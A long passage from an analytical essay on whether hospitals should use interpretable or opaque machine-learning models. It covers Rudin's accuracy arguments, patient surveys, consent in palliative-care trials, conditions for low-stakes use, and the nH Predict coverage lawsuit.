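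She objects to explanations because they come from a second program, usually a simpler imitation of the opaque model. If the imitation were perfect, the hospital could use it in place of the original. An imperfect one that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong about the model for one patient in ten, and a doctor cannot tell which patients those are.

A second model built to explain an opaque one could match its every prediction and still misstate the reasons for them. In Rudin's example, a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again might use age and criminal record but not race. Because both inputs are correlated with race in the data, an explanatory model that used race could reproduce many of the predictions, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the original model had used race too.

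This argument is strong against models that imitate the network, but weaker against tools that report something narrower about it. For example, a program might delete the mistaken brain-tumour code from the Stanford patient's record and report that the network's score falls from 0.92 to 0.60. That report would be accurate but incomplete, because it leaves out how the tumour code combines with other codes. Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations, but this one would still have exposed the error.

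Rudin also points out that people who act on a score often know things that are not in the database. Harman might learn from a nurse that a patient has stopped eating. To decide whether to treat the patient as higher-risk than the score suggests, she needs to know whether the score already reflects this through, say, a low albumin level in a blood test. She can look for such a term in an additive model, but she can't check an opaque one, so she may count the same fact twice or not at all.

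The other half of Rudin's case concerns accuracy. She calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful items such as ages, diagnoses and test results. Her technical reason involves what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is close to that of the best one:

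error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is a small allowance, such as one percentage point. A hospital has a limited number of records, and they are rarely enough to single out one model as the best. Many models may therefore fit about equally well while giving different predictions for individual patients. If the set is large and varied, some of its members can probably be approximated by something simple, and that simple model would be nearly as accurate as the best.

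The Pittsburgh results are consistent with this. Cooper and colleagues had each model pick the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. Whether the models picked 10% or 60% of the patients, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other, but they made different mistakes. When five of the models each picked 60% of the patients, 58 of the patients who died had been picked by exactly one model, and 33 had been picked by all five. One of the simplest models needed only nine inputs and ten fitted numbers.

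Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common and that they probably contain simple models, but she writes that those models may be hard to find. Searching for the best short list of rules is computationally difficult, and many data scientists have no training in it. So a hospital has good reason to look for a readable model, but no guarantee that one exists for its own problem.

One of Rudin's main examples is also weaker than it looks. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs, and she reports that a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offences is equally accurate. But as she notes, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is good evidence against paying for a secret formula but little evidence of what a neural network could achieve.

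When her team worked on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. They gained more by reading their results and correcting the faults they found in the data, and their most accurate final models were simple. Caruana and colleagues also found a fault in their data this way. Their model's heart rate curve looked odd, and when they investigated they found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database stored normal values as zero. It stored missing values the same way. Someone working with an opaque model could have found this by inspecting the data, but would have had less reason to look.

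### What doctors do with the output

Rudin mostly argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. As Hatherley and colleagues argue in disagreeing with London, interpretable models may do patients more good even where they are less accurate.

An interpretable model that identifies fewer patients can still help more of them if doctors act on its flags more often. Suppose an opaque model flags 60 of every 100 patients who need a service, and doctors follow up half of its flags, so 30 patients benefit. An interpretable model flags only 50, but doctors understand the flags and follow up 80% of them, so 40 patients benefit. These figures are invented, but research on algorithm aversion makes the situation plausible. Hatherley and colleagues cite studies in which people rejected an algorithm's advice even though following it would have produced better results. They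 did so more often when they were experts, had seen the algorithm make a mistake, or found it opaque. All three conditions could apply to a hospital doctor who has seen a model flag a patient because of a tumour the patient does not have.

Hatherley and colleagues add that designers should take this reluctance seriously even if it is a prejudice, since a model that doctors ignore cannot help anyone. They also cite interviews with pathologists, some of whom wanted a system to direct them to suspicious areas of an image. These pathologists would then examine the areas themselves, so they did not need the system to be very accurate. Harman used the Stanford list in a similar way, reading each chart before doing anything.

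The argument shows that the less accurate model could be better for patients, but not that it usually is. Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which patients did better because their doctors had an interpretable model. They accept that opaque models could bring substantial benefits and do not want to ban them, but they dispute the assumption that the more accurate model must be the better choice.

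### How much accuracy is lost

The widest comparison of machine learning with logistic regression supports Rudin. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 71 studies that had tried both methods on the same clinical problem. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by roughly the difference between an AUROC of 0.75 and one of 0.81. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore have come from poorly designed comparisons.

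But the typical study in the review had only about 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs. Complex models need a lot of data to find patterns that a regression misses, so the review's findings may not apply to a hospital with millions of records. The review also covered logistic regression in general, and some of those regressions may have been hard to interpret.

Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, trained neural networks on the full records of 216,221 hospital stays at two American centres. For deaths in hospital, the networks reached AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93 at the two centres, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a conventional score with 28 factors. A logistic regression on the full records, reported in the supplement, reached 0.93 and 0.91. For readmissions, the regression was one or two points behind the networks.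 Most of the improvement over the conventional score came from using more of the record, and the networks added only a little more.

A difference of two points is small, but the pneumonia study shows how a small difference can translate into deaths. Cooper and colleagues tested two of their methods many times on different random splits of the data. When each method picked out the 30% of patients most likely to survive, 0.9% of those chosen by the neural network died, compared with 1.5% of those chosen by a method that looks up similar past patients. The gap is less than one percentage point, but among 1,000 patients sent home it would mean 15 deaths instead of 9. (Neither method is readable, so the gap shows how much a small difference in performance can matter, not how much performance is lost by requiring a readable model.) Several of the same researchers drew this lesson in a follow-up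 study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which calls for models with the highest possible predictive performance.

Recent models use far more data. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models on the records of 118 million patients from hospitals that use Epic's software. The models learn to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word, and can then simulate what might happen to a patient. On 78 tasks, they generally matched or beat models built specifically for each one. These results come from the developers and include ties, so they do not show that interpretable models are obsolete. They do point to an advantage that the earlier comparisons could not measure, which is that a model already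 trained on millions of patients can be applied to a problem for which a hospital has few cases of its own. A regression fitted to those few cases uses no other data.

### The limits of reading

Rajkomar's regression also illustrates a problem with using only readable models. It was nearly as accurate as the network, but it used so many inputs that no doctor could have read it through. The additive model for readmission has the same problem, with 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues answer that usually fewer than 100 of them matter for any one patient, and that a doctor can start with the largest. For one high-risk patient, the top terms were all drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy, which suggested that treatment was not going well. Reading the top terms helps a doctor understand one patient's score, but it doesn't let anyone check the whole model in advance,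 as the Pittsburgh team did with its readable models. Rudin often measures readability by how few terms a model has, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. By that standard, a model with thousands of terms is hardly readable.

Correlated inputs add terms to the model and make them harder to interpret. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining the model can change the curves for the others. If a hospital deleted asthma from the pneumonia data and retrained the model, the curve for wheezing might absorb part of asthma's effect, and patients with asthma would still get scores that were too low. A doctor checking the new model would find no asthma term and might think the problem was solved. Setting the asthma term to zero without retraining avoids this, but someone has to know to do it.

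People who read an interpretable model also catch only the mistakes they recognise. The 2015 model gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, these patients got care earlier or more aggressively. Both conditions were among the inputs in the 1990s, when the team had readable rules and a readable regression, but nobody recognised the problem then. The team noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted something every doctor knows.

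An error that agrees with medical expectations is harder to spot. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, making them more likely to die, although the jump could also be a chance feature of the data. A doctor who saw the curve would expect risk to rise with age and might well approve it, even if part of the rise was the effect of worse care.

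The case for readable models is weakest for free text and images. Each of the 46 pneumonia items was meaningful on its own, but a single pixel or word usually is not. A readable model that counted words would find "brain" and "tumor" in the Stanford doctor's note "No brain tumor" and could easily raise the patient's risk, whereas a complex language model can account for the "no". Rudin concedes that deep learning has large advantages with images and that readability is much harder to define there. Her group has built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known examples. A user can see, for example, that the network classified a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resembled those of other sparrows. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. They show which parts the network matched, but may not show what made those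 parts similar, and telling sparrows apart is quite different from reading a chest scan.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model therefore depends on the data, and Rudin's policy proposals allow for this. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. The milder rule is easier to defend because it does not assume how the two kinds of model will compare. At Stanford, it would have meant fitting an additive model to the same training records and comparing it with the network on the same test patients. If the two had performed equally well, the hospital would have had little reason to give Harman a list she could not read.

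## The case that patients are owed reasons

Neither Harman nor the patients on Stanford's list could see the reasons behind its scores. Some ethicists consider this a serious fault, however accurate the list is. They think a doctor owes the patient an explanation even when the prediction is correct, because the patient has to make decisions in light of it and may want to dispute it.

Suppose a man with heart failure is in hospital for the third time this year. Overnight, a model like Stanford's flags him as likely to die within twelve months. In the morning a palliative-care doctor he has never met visits him, and he asks why she has come. She could tell him that a computer program picked out his record. She could list the model's drivers, the inputs that raised his score most, such as his number of admissions and the code for heart failure. Or she could give him the clinical facts she found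 in his chart: he gets breathless walking to the bathroom, he has lost weight, and his cardiologist has written that the drugs are no longer helping much.

All of these answers could be true. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) argue that what makes something explainable depends on the audience and the purpose. An engineer looking for miscoded scans would want to know which factors drove the prediction, but these may be of little use to the patient. Which answer the doctor owes the patient depends on why she owes him one.

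### Deciding together

In shared decision-making, doctor and patient choose a treatment together, using the doctor's medical knowledge and the patient's own priorities. The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in 2021 that opaque models threaten this practice. A doctor who doesn't know why a model recommends one treatment cannot help the patient weigh it against the alternatives. A model trained to maximise survival may also rank a harsh treatment that adds two months above a gentler one, and a patient who would rather spend the time at home needs to know that the ranking is based on survival.

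Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe a friend whose cancer had gone after a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors, whom she found very pushy, urged her to have another round because a program predicted that it would make the cancer less likely to return. They could not tell her which cancers the program handled best, what it based the prediction on, or when it was last evaluated. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the problem well, because she had to weigh the misery of more chemotherapy against a benefit that nobody could properly describe.

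Good testing could have supplied much of what she lacked, namely how far her risk would fall and how reliable the program was for patients like her, without explaining the program's inner workings. The man with heart failure is in a similar position. He has to decide whether to talk about his prognosis, and perhaps later whether to continue treatment, so he needs to know what is wrong with him, how it is likely to progress and what anyone can do about it. The facts in his chart help with all of this more than the drivers do, since his admissions are a sign of his illness and he can't change them.

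### Explaining as part of good care

Another argument rests on a doctor's ordinary duties. The American Medical Association's code of ethics gives patients a right to ask questions about their condition and treatment and to have their doctor answer them. Patients who understand a frightening diagnosis may find it easier to accept, and those who know why they are taking an unpleasant drug may be more willing to continue. Answering patients' questions also shows them respect. A doctor who can only pass on a program's output provides worse care in these respects, even when the output is right.

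London points out that doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. Those who hold that patients are owed reasons reply that the doctor still knows which facts about her patient led her to choose it. She can also look up who took part in the trials, and she might decide against the drug if her patient was much older than any of the participants. With an opaque model, she cannot tell which facts about the patient affected the output. This reply is effective for a model that recommends treatments, but less so for a mortality flag, because the doctor does not prescribe anything based on the flag.

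The argument also allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque model if she can confirm its output herself, as a writer can check a word that a spellchecker has underlined. She may also use one for a desperate patient who has little to lose and consents. This second exception makes most sense for last-chance treatments and is harder to apply to palliative patients flagged by a model. The flag offers no treatment, and a dying patient can lose a good deal from a badly judged conversation about death.

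The bedside case fits better under the exception for outputs that a doctor can confirm. She probably can't confirm from the chart that the man's risk of death is 90%, because doctors predict survival poorly. But she can confirm that he is breathless, is losing weight and has never discussed what he wants, which is enough to justify a visit. Some services make this check a formal step. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* describes a trial in which specialists review the 40 highest-scoring primary-care patients each week. They see clinical information beside each name, read the full chart if necessary, and can reject a patient for 90 days.

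Sometimes the doctor will find nothing in the chart to support a visit. She can stay away, even though the model may have detected something real, or she can go and admit that the flag is her only reason. By the argument from good care, she should stay away. This limits the model to finding patients whose needs are clear once someone reads their charts. That could still be most of its value, since Stanford's original problem was that specialists had no time to read every chart.

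### Contesting a place in the queue

A patient whom the model ranks low may have more to complain about than the man at the bedside, who has at least received attention. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation, and one reason to want such a right is that people cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) make a similar case about scarce medical resources in *"Just" accuracy?*. They agree with London that accuracy helps a health service get the most benefit from what it has, but they argue that a fair procedure must also be open to scrutiny. A patient who drops down a transplant list may ask why, especially if he could die without the organ.

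Their main example is the allocation of donor livers. Most countries have ranked candidates with a score based on three blood-test results, so a candidate who doubts his rank can ask whether those results are correct. A newer British system uses 7 items about the donor and 21 about the recipient. It is harder to follow, but people can still see how much each item counts. Neural networks may predict transplant outcomes more accurately, but they do not show how much each item counts. Even if the designers leave out a patient's occupation or ethnicity, the network may infer it from other items, and a rejected patient would struggle to find this out. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for such inferences could make the matching less accurate.

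Some who argue that patients are owed reasons are less worried about an opaque model that decides who gets an intensive-care bed first, provided that everyone gets one eventually. They want more caution when some patients will go without. Palliative care is hard to assign to either case, because a patient near the back of the queue may die before the team reaches her.

Suppose another patient is as ill as the man and in more pain, but had most of her earlier treatment at a different hospital. Her record here contains few codes, so the model gives her a low score, and nobody on the palliative team reads her chart or visits her. To object, she would have to know that a list exists and that it depends on this hospital's codes, but she has had no visit that might prompt her to ask. A right to an explanation on request would therefore do little for her. She would gain more if her own doctor could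 still refer her, as doctors at Stanford could, and if the hospital regularly checked which patients the model was missing.

### Who answers for a mistake

In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens worried about who would be answerable when a doctor relies on an opaque system. If the system is wrong, the doctor may say that she trusted a well-tested program, while its developer says that she had the final decision. If she wrongly overrides the system, people may accuse her of ignoring good advice. Rueda and colleagues add that it is hard to assign responsibility when nobody can retrace the steps that led to a decision. They also warn that companies that do not have to answer for their programs will have an incentive to make them harder to understand.

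If the doctor who read the man's chart was wrong to visit him, she can say what she saw and why she thought it was enough. But she cannot answer for the team not seeing the woman downstairs, whom she has never heard of. The people who chose the model, set its threshold and decided how many patients the team would see are responsible for that. They can defend or change those choices without being able to explain any single score. An explanation could help them discover what went wrong, but holding someone responsible does not by itself require an explanation for every patient.

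### Hunches and institutions

As London pointed out, clinicians' own judgements are often hard to explain too. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* describes clinicians as making informed guesses that fit the known facts. If a nurse's hunch had led the palliative-care doctor to review the man's chart, few people would think the doctor owed him an account of how the hunch arose. It is hard to see why the doctor should owe him more when a flag prompted the review instead.

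This reply is persuasive when the nurse's hunch or the model's flag only prompts someone to look, but it is weaker when a score determines who gets seen. A colleague can question the nurse, and her blind spots affect the patients on her ward, whereas a flaw in the model can affect every patient whose record contains the same misleading entry.

Theunissen and Browning reply that a hospital can justify using a tool without explaining each output. They think doctors need an "institutional explanation", which covers what the tool is for, how its makers designed and tested it, where it works well, and how often someone audits it. A dermatologist would defend her reliability in much the same way, by describing her supervised training and the skin types she knows best, and admitting that she sometimes makes mistakes. An accuracy figure alone can mislead. Google's program for detecting diabetic eye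 disease was about 90% accurate on clear, well-lit photographs, but in clinics it struggled with blurred and off-centre ones and became a burden to the nurses using it.

At Stanford, Harman could have learned from an institutional explanation that the model counted codes and ignored free text. She would then have known to check the codes of everyone on the list, including the patient with no brain tumour, without needing an explanation of any individual score. The man at the bedside would gain less, because he asked why the doctor had come to him, and telling him that the hospital had tested its software would not answer his question. A hospital also has to know these facts about its model before it can explain them, and the gaps that Lu and colleagues found in Epic's documentation suggest that many hospitals do not.

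### What patients and the public prefer

If explanations are for the benefit of patients, it matters how much patients want them. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put the question to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, whom the organisers chose to resemble the English population. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four situations in which a computer might make a decision. In each they chose between a system that was less accurate than human experts but fully explained, one that matched the experts and offered a partial explanation, and one that beat the experts but explained nothing. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

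| Situation | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

Jurors who favoured accuracy in the medical cases said it would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came out. The comparison fits the patient who gets the kidney, but the patients who do not get it have more reason to ask how it was allocated. The choice of witnesses could also have influenced the votes, because the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who might use the systems.

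A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) gave each of 1,027 adults 12 sets of three imaginary hospital systems, which differed in six features, and asked them to pick one system or none from each set. They calculated from these choices how much each feature mattered. Whether a physician kept responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight, the level of explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8%, and performance for only 6.6%.

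These percentages depend on the options offered. Every system in the survey performed at least as well as a doctor, so respondents never had to accept worse care in exchange for an explanation. Ploug and colleagues say that including worse systems would probably have changed how much weight respondents gave to performance. But the jurors' fully explained system was less accurate than human experts, so people may value explanations highly only until they have to accept substandard care to get them. If an interpretable model loses little accuracy, as Rudin argues is common with structured data, a hospital's choice looks more like the Danish respondents' than the jurors'. The best explanation in the Danish survey was only as good as a doctor's explanation of her own decision, which is far less than a full account of a network's weights.

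In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits in which a program diagnosed a rash. This time some of the programs were worse than a general practitioner, and performance mattered most. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the program was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence raised the chance by 18.4 points, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration raised it by 11.1. The survey did not test the effect of explanations. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. About 42% said they would not rely on a system if neither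 they nor their clinician could trace how it reached decisions.

The Danish and American respondents both strongly preferred to have a clinician involved, which supports having a doctor read the chart and take responsibility for the visit. But neither the respondents nor the jurors were asked about predictions of death. A majority vote also cannot remove a duty to the patients who do want reasons, though it is evidence against the idea that every patient wants a technical explanation or would accept a less accurate diagnosis to get one.

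### Telling patients about the flag

A patient can ask about a model only if he knows the hospital uses one. Theunissen and Browning expect hospitals to rarely discuss triage systems with the patients whose care depends on them. In Relias Media's *Use Caution if Machine Learning Models Are Used to Predict Mortality*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman likewise notes that conversations about these tools do not always happen, and urges doctors to be frank. He suggests telling patients that a computer system with access to millions of cases assists the hospital's clinicians, that the physician still makes the recommendation, and that they are welcome to ask questions.

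Two American trials did not ask patients for consent to the intervention. In the Pennsylvania trial, Manz, Parikh and colleagues used a model to predict which cancer patients might die within 180 days (*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, 2020). Their programme e-mailed clinicians about their record of serious illness conversations (structured talks about prognosis and goals), gave them a list of up to six high-risk patients for the coming week, and texted them on the morning of each appointment. The list described these patients as people "who may benefit" from such a conversation. None of these steps involved telling the patients about the prediction.

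*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports the Tennessee trial, which made palliative referral the default for patients whom an algorithm selected. If a clinician did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse telephoned the patient and followed a script to offer a visit. Of the 265 patients whose clinicians did not opt out, 166 (63%) accepted. Patients could refuse the visit, but they had not agreed beforehand to let the algorithm score them.

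The ethics boards waived consent in both trials on the grounds that each study evaluated a health-system initiative that posed minimal risk to clinicians and patients. This is a reasonable view of a prompt to offer a conversation or an appointment. Asking for consent would also have been awkward, because asking to calculate a patient's risk of dying raises the subject before the doctor can introduce it with care. But a waiver of research consent does not settle what a doctor should say when she talks to the patient. The boards' reasoning also would not cover a hospital that used a score to refuse treatment, because the risk would no longer be minimal.

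The Tennessee algorithm makes it easier for doctors to be honest with patients because it is not opaque. It adds up points for risk factors based on national palliative-care guidelines, and clinicians received a message explaining the reason for each referral. The risk factors are largely clinical facts that a doctor could discuss with the patient anyway. With an opaque model, the doctor has to find such facts herself.

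The doctor would also need to use Klugman's wording with care at the bedside. If she mentions a computer system, the man may ask what it predicted, and the true answer is that he will probably die within a year. Not all patients want to know this, so she should find out how much he wants to hear before she gives him a number. She could begin by saying that the hospital uses a program to look for patients who might need more support, that it picked out his record, and that she then read his notes and saw how breathless he had become. This answers his question truthfully and lets him correct her if she has misread his situation. If he asks what raised his score, she may have to say that she doesn't know.

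## The case for opaque models when stakes are low and a clinician decides

Some people accept an opaque model when the stakes are low and a clinician decides, but reject it for other purposes. They think how people use the model's output matters most. A doctor who can't say what raised a patient's score has still read the notes herself, and the patient can still send her away.

Avati and colleagues defend their own network by arguing that the value of explaining a prediction depends on the action that follows. If a program made clinical decisions by itself, clinicians would need explanations to trust it. Their program only saves a palliative-care doctor from reading every chart, and she looks closely at the patient's history before deciding whether to offer a consultation. An explanation therefore only has to show her that a flagged patient's chart is worth reading.

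They also mention that explanations can be useful beyond the individual patient. If the explanations stop making sense, the hospital's patients may have changed since the team trained the model, and the model may need retraining. An opaque model lacks this warning sign, even in a low-stakes use. The hospital could still detect the change by comparing predicted risks with deaths, but it might have to wait a year because the model predicts 12 months ahead.

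### What makes the stakes low

The stakes depend on what happens if the score is wrong, however ill the patient is. A patient with a predicted risk of 95% is probably dying, but if a flag leads only to a chart review, a mistaken flag does very little harm.

A score can also be too low. The Stanford network missed about two-thirds of the test patients who died within the window. Missed patients are no worse off than before if the hospital still takes ordinary referrals, but if the list replaces referrals, any whom a doctor would have referred now go unseen. Two hospitals could differ in this way even with the same model, threshold and doctor reading the charts.

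The argument from stakes therefore relies on several conditions:

1. The action offers care and withholds none, so a false alarm uses up staff time but doesn't cost the patient any treatment.
2. People can reverse the action if it turns out to be a mistake.
3. A clinician reviews the patient independently before acting. She needs time to read the chart, evidence other than the score, and freedom to disagree with the score without being penalised.
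4. The patient can refuse whatever the flag leads to.
5. Patients without a flag keep their usual route to care.

Each condition protects against a different failure. Even a careful reviewer can't help a patient if she never opens the chart, and the right to refuse doesn't help a patient the hospital is turning away.

The use of a readable model can fail these conditions too. The Pittsburgh team built its pneumonia models to choose patients for treatment at home, so a mistakenly low risk score could have sent home someone who needed hospital care, even if the model was readable. When a use meets the conditions, other safeguards limit the harm from errors that nobody can find by reading the model. These safeguards make an opaque model tolerable, but they give a hospital no reason to prefer one to a readable model that performs equally well.

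### Four uses compared

| Condition | Palliative-care outreach | Emergency-department queue | Last intensive-care bed | Ending nursing-facility coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers care, withholds none | Yes, if staff have time | No, others wait longer | No | No |
| Reversible | Mostly | Until someone deteriorates | Rarely | Payment yes, missed care no |
| Independent review first | Yes | If a nurse assesses everyone | Possible, but hard | Disputed in court |
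| Patient can refuse | Yes | Cannot refuse a longer wait | Cannot refuse being turned away | Can only appeal |
| Others keep usual route | Yes | Only if staff can override the order | No | Yes, they stay covered |

Stanford's outreach comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Harman reads the chart, the patient can decline the visit, and other doctors can still refer patients the model missed. The visit isn't fully reversible, because a patient who hears she will probably die within a year can't forget it if the prediction is wrong. Harman can reduce this risk by starting with symptoms and wishes, and discussing prognosis only if the patient wants to.

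In an emergency department, a model that changes the order of the queue always delays someone. If one doctor has six patients waiting and spends 20 minutes with each, moving the last patient to the front means she is seen 100 minutes sooner and the other five are each seen 20 minutes later. The total wait is unchanged, so the move helps only if time matters more to her than to the others. That is likely if she has sepsis, but if the model has overestimated her risk and one of the five is having a heart attack, the delay could kill him. Allowing the model only to move patients up would not prevent this, because moving one patient up still pushes others back.

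A nurse who assesses every patient on arrival could catch some of an opaque model's mistakes, provided she can overrule its score. The model is easier to defend if it prompts her to look at a patient again than if it decides the order in which patients are seen. The hospital could also limit how long patients wait at each level of urgency and have staff recheck them in the waiting room.

Allocating the last intensive-care bed is harder still, because if two patients need it, one has to go without and may die before another is free. A doctor can review both patients, but she can't easily confirm from their charts that one has a 60% chance of survival and the other 50%. Beil and colleagues warn that a falsely pessimistic prognosis can become self-fulfilling if nobody checks it. They also point out that a model may predict a low chance of survival for patients from a disadvantaged group because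 it has learned from a marker, such as body weight, that correlates with social status.

Beil and colleagues want rules and boundaries for predictions that inform irreversible decisions, including a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. If the estimates of 60% and 50% could each be off by 15 points, they would be a poor basis for choosing between the two patients. When a doctor and a patient disagree about what a probability means, Beil and colleagues suggest observing the patient for a while to gather more data. This is sensible when beds are free, but observing a patient in the last bed prevents anyone else from using it.

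London's argument is strongest in this case. If an opaque model is better at predicting who will survive, using a less accurate score could send the bed to the wrong patient more often. The argument from stakes does not refute this, because high stakes make inaccuracy more harmful as well as making safeguards more necessary. But someone who wants the model to allocate the bed can't justify that by saying little depends on the score. They would need evidence from trials that it saves lives, and they would still have to answer Rueda and colleagues' objection that patients must be able to contest how a hospital allocates scarce resources.

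### The nH Predict lawsuit

Older Americans can receive their Medicare benefits through private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, these plans cover time in a skilled nursing facility only while the patient meets certain criteria, such as needing skilled care every day. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages these stays for the company's plans. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the stay will last.

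In November 2023, a lawsuit began in federal court in Minnesota over UnitedHealth's alleged use of this tool to end or refuse coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a critical article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

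The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and threatened to fire employees who didn't follow it, according to Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025). They also allege that when patients won an appeal, the company immediately issued another denial. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

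UnitedHealth denies that its tool, nH Predict, decides coverage. In 2023 a spokesman described it as a guide for providers and families (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a fuller account. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities and use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review whether a stay is still necessary. They can approve more time but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, one of about 122 physician medical directors decides the case using Medicare's criteria. The company says the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict.

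Press reports often give the tool a "90% error rate". This figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which UnitedHealth disputes. The complaint also claims that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. If both figures are correct, then out of 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20 and won about 18, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the error rate lower among the rest, but some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal.

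In February 2025 Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the other two to continue, for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he did not find that UnitedHealth had done what they described. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's statement in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians make decisions about customers' care. The court will have to decide whether the company kept that promise, but not whether using a prediction to end coverage is reasonable, because Tunheim dismissed the claims that raised that question.

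The same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. The judge deferred the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage. The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't show that the predictions caused the increase, since naviHealth took over managing the stays at the same time.

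The case was still in pretrial in September 2026. At a hearing on 1 September, the judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

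At Stanford, and at UnitedHealth by its own account, a prediction helps determine when a clinician reviews a patient, and the clinician then makes the decision. But a review at Stanford can lead to an additional service, whereas UnitedHealth's nursing-facility review can end one the patient already has. A clinician's involvement is therefore not enough to make the stakes low. Even on the company's account, predicting too short a stay could cause a review to happen earlier than the patient wants.

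If the plaintiffs are right about the threat of dismissal, the review was not independent either. A high rate of agreement between predicted and actual stays would not settle this, because the tool could have been accurate or staff could have followed it. It would be more useful to know what happened when a patient's own doctor wanted a longer stay than nH Predict had estimated. A successful appeal might recover the cost of care, but it couldn't restore the weeks of rehabilitation missed by a patient who went home because she couldn't pay.

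### Rationing an extra service

Palliative-care outreach can also fail the conditions when staff are scarce. Suppose a team can see ten new patients a week. Without a model, all ten come from doctors' referrals, and seven have serious unmet needs. With a model, the team sees five flagged patients, four of whom have such needs, and the five most urgent referred patients, all of whom do. It now reaches nine patients with serious needs instead of seven, but the other five referred patients have to wait, including two with serious needs, even though the hospital describes the outreach as an extra service.

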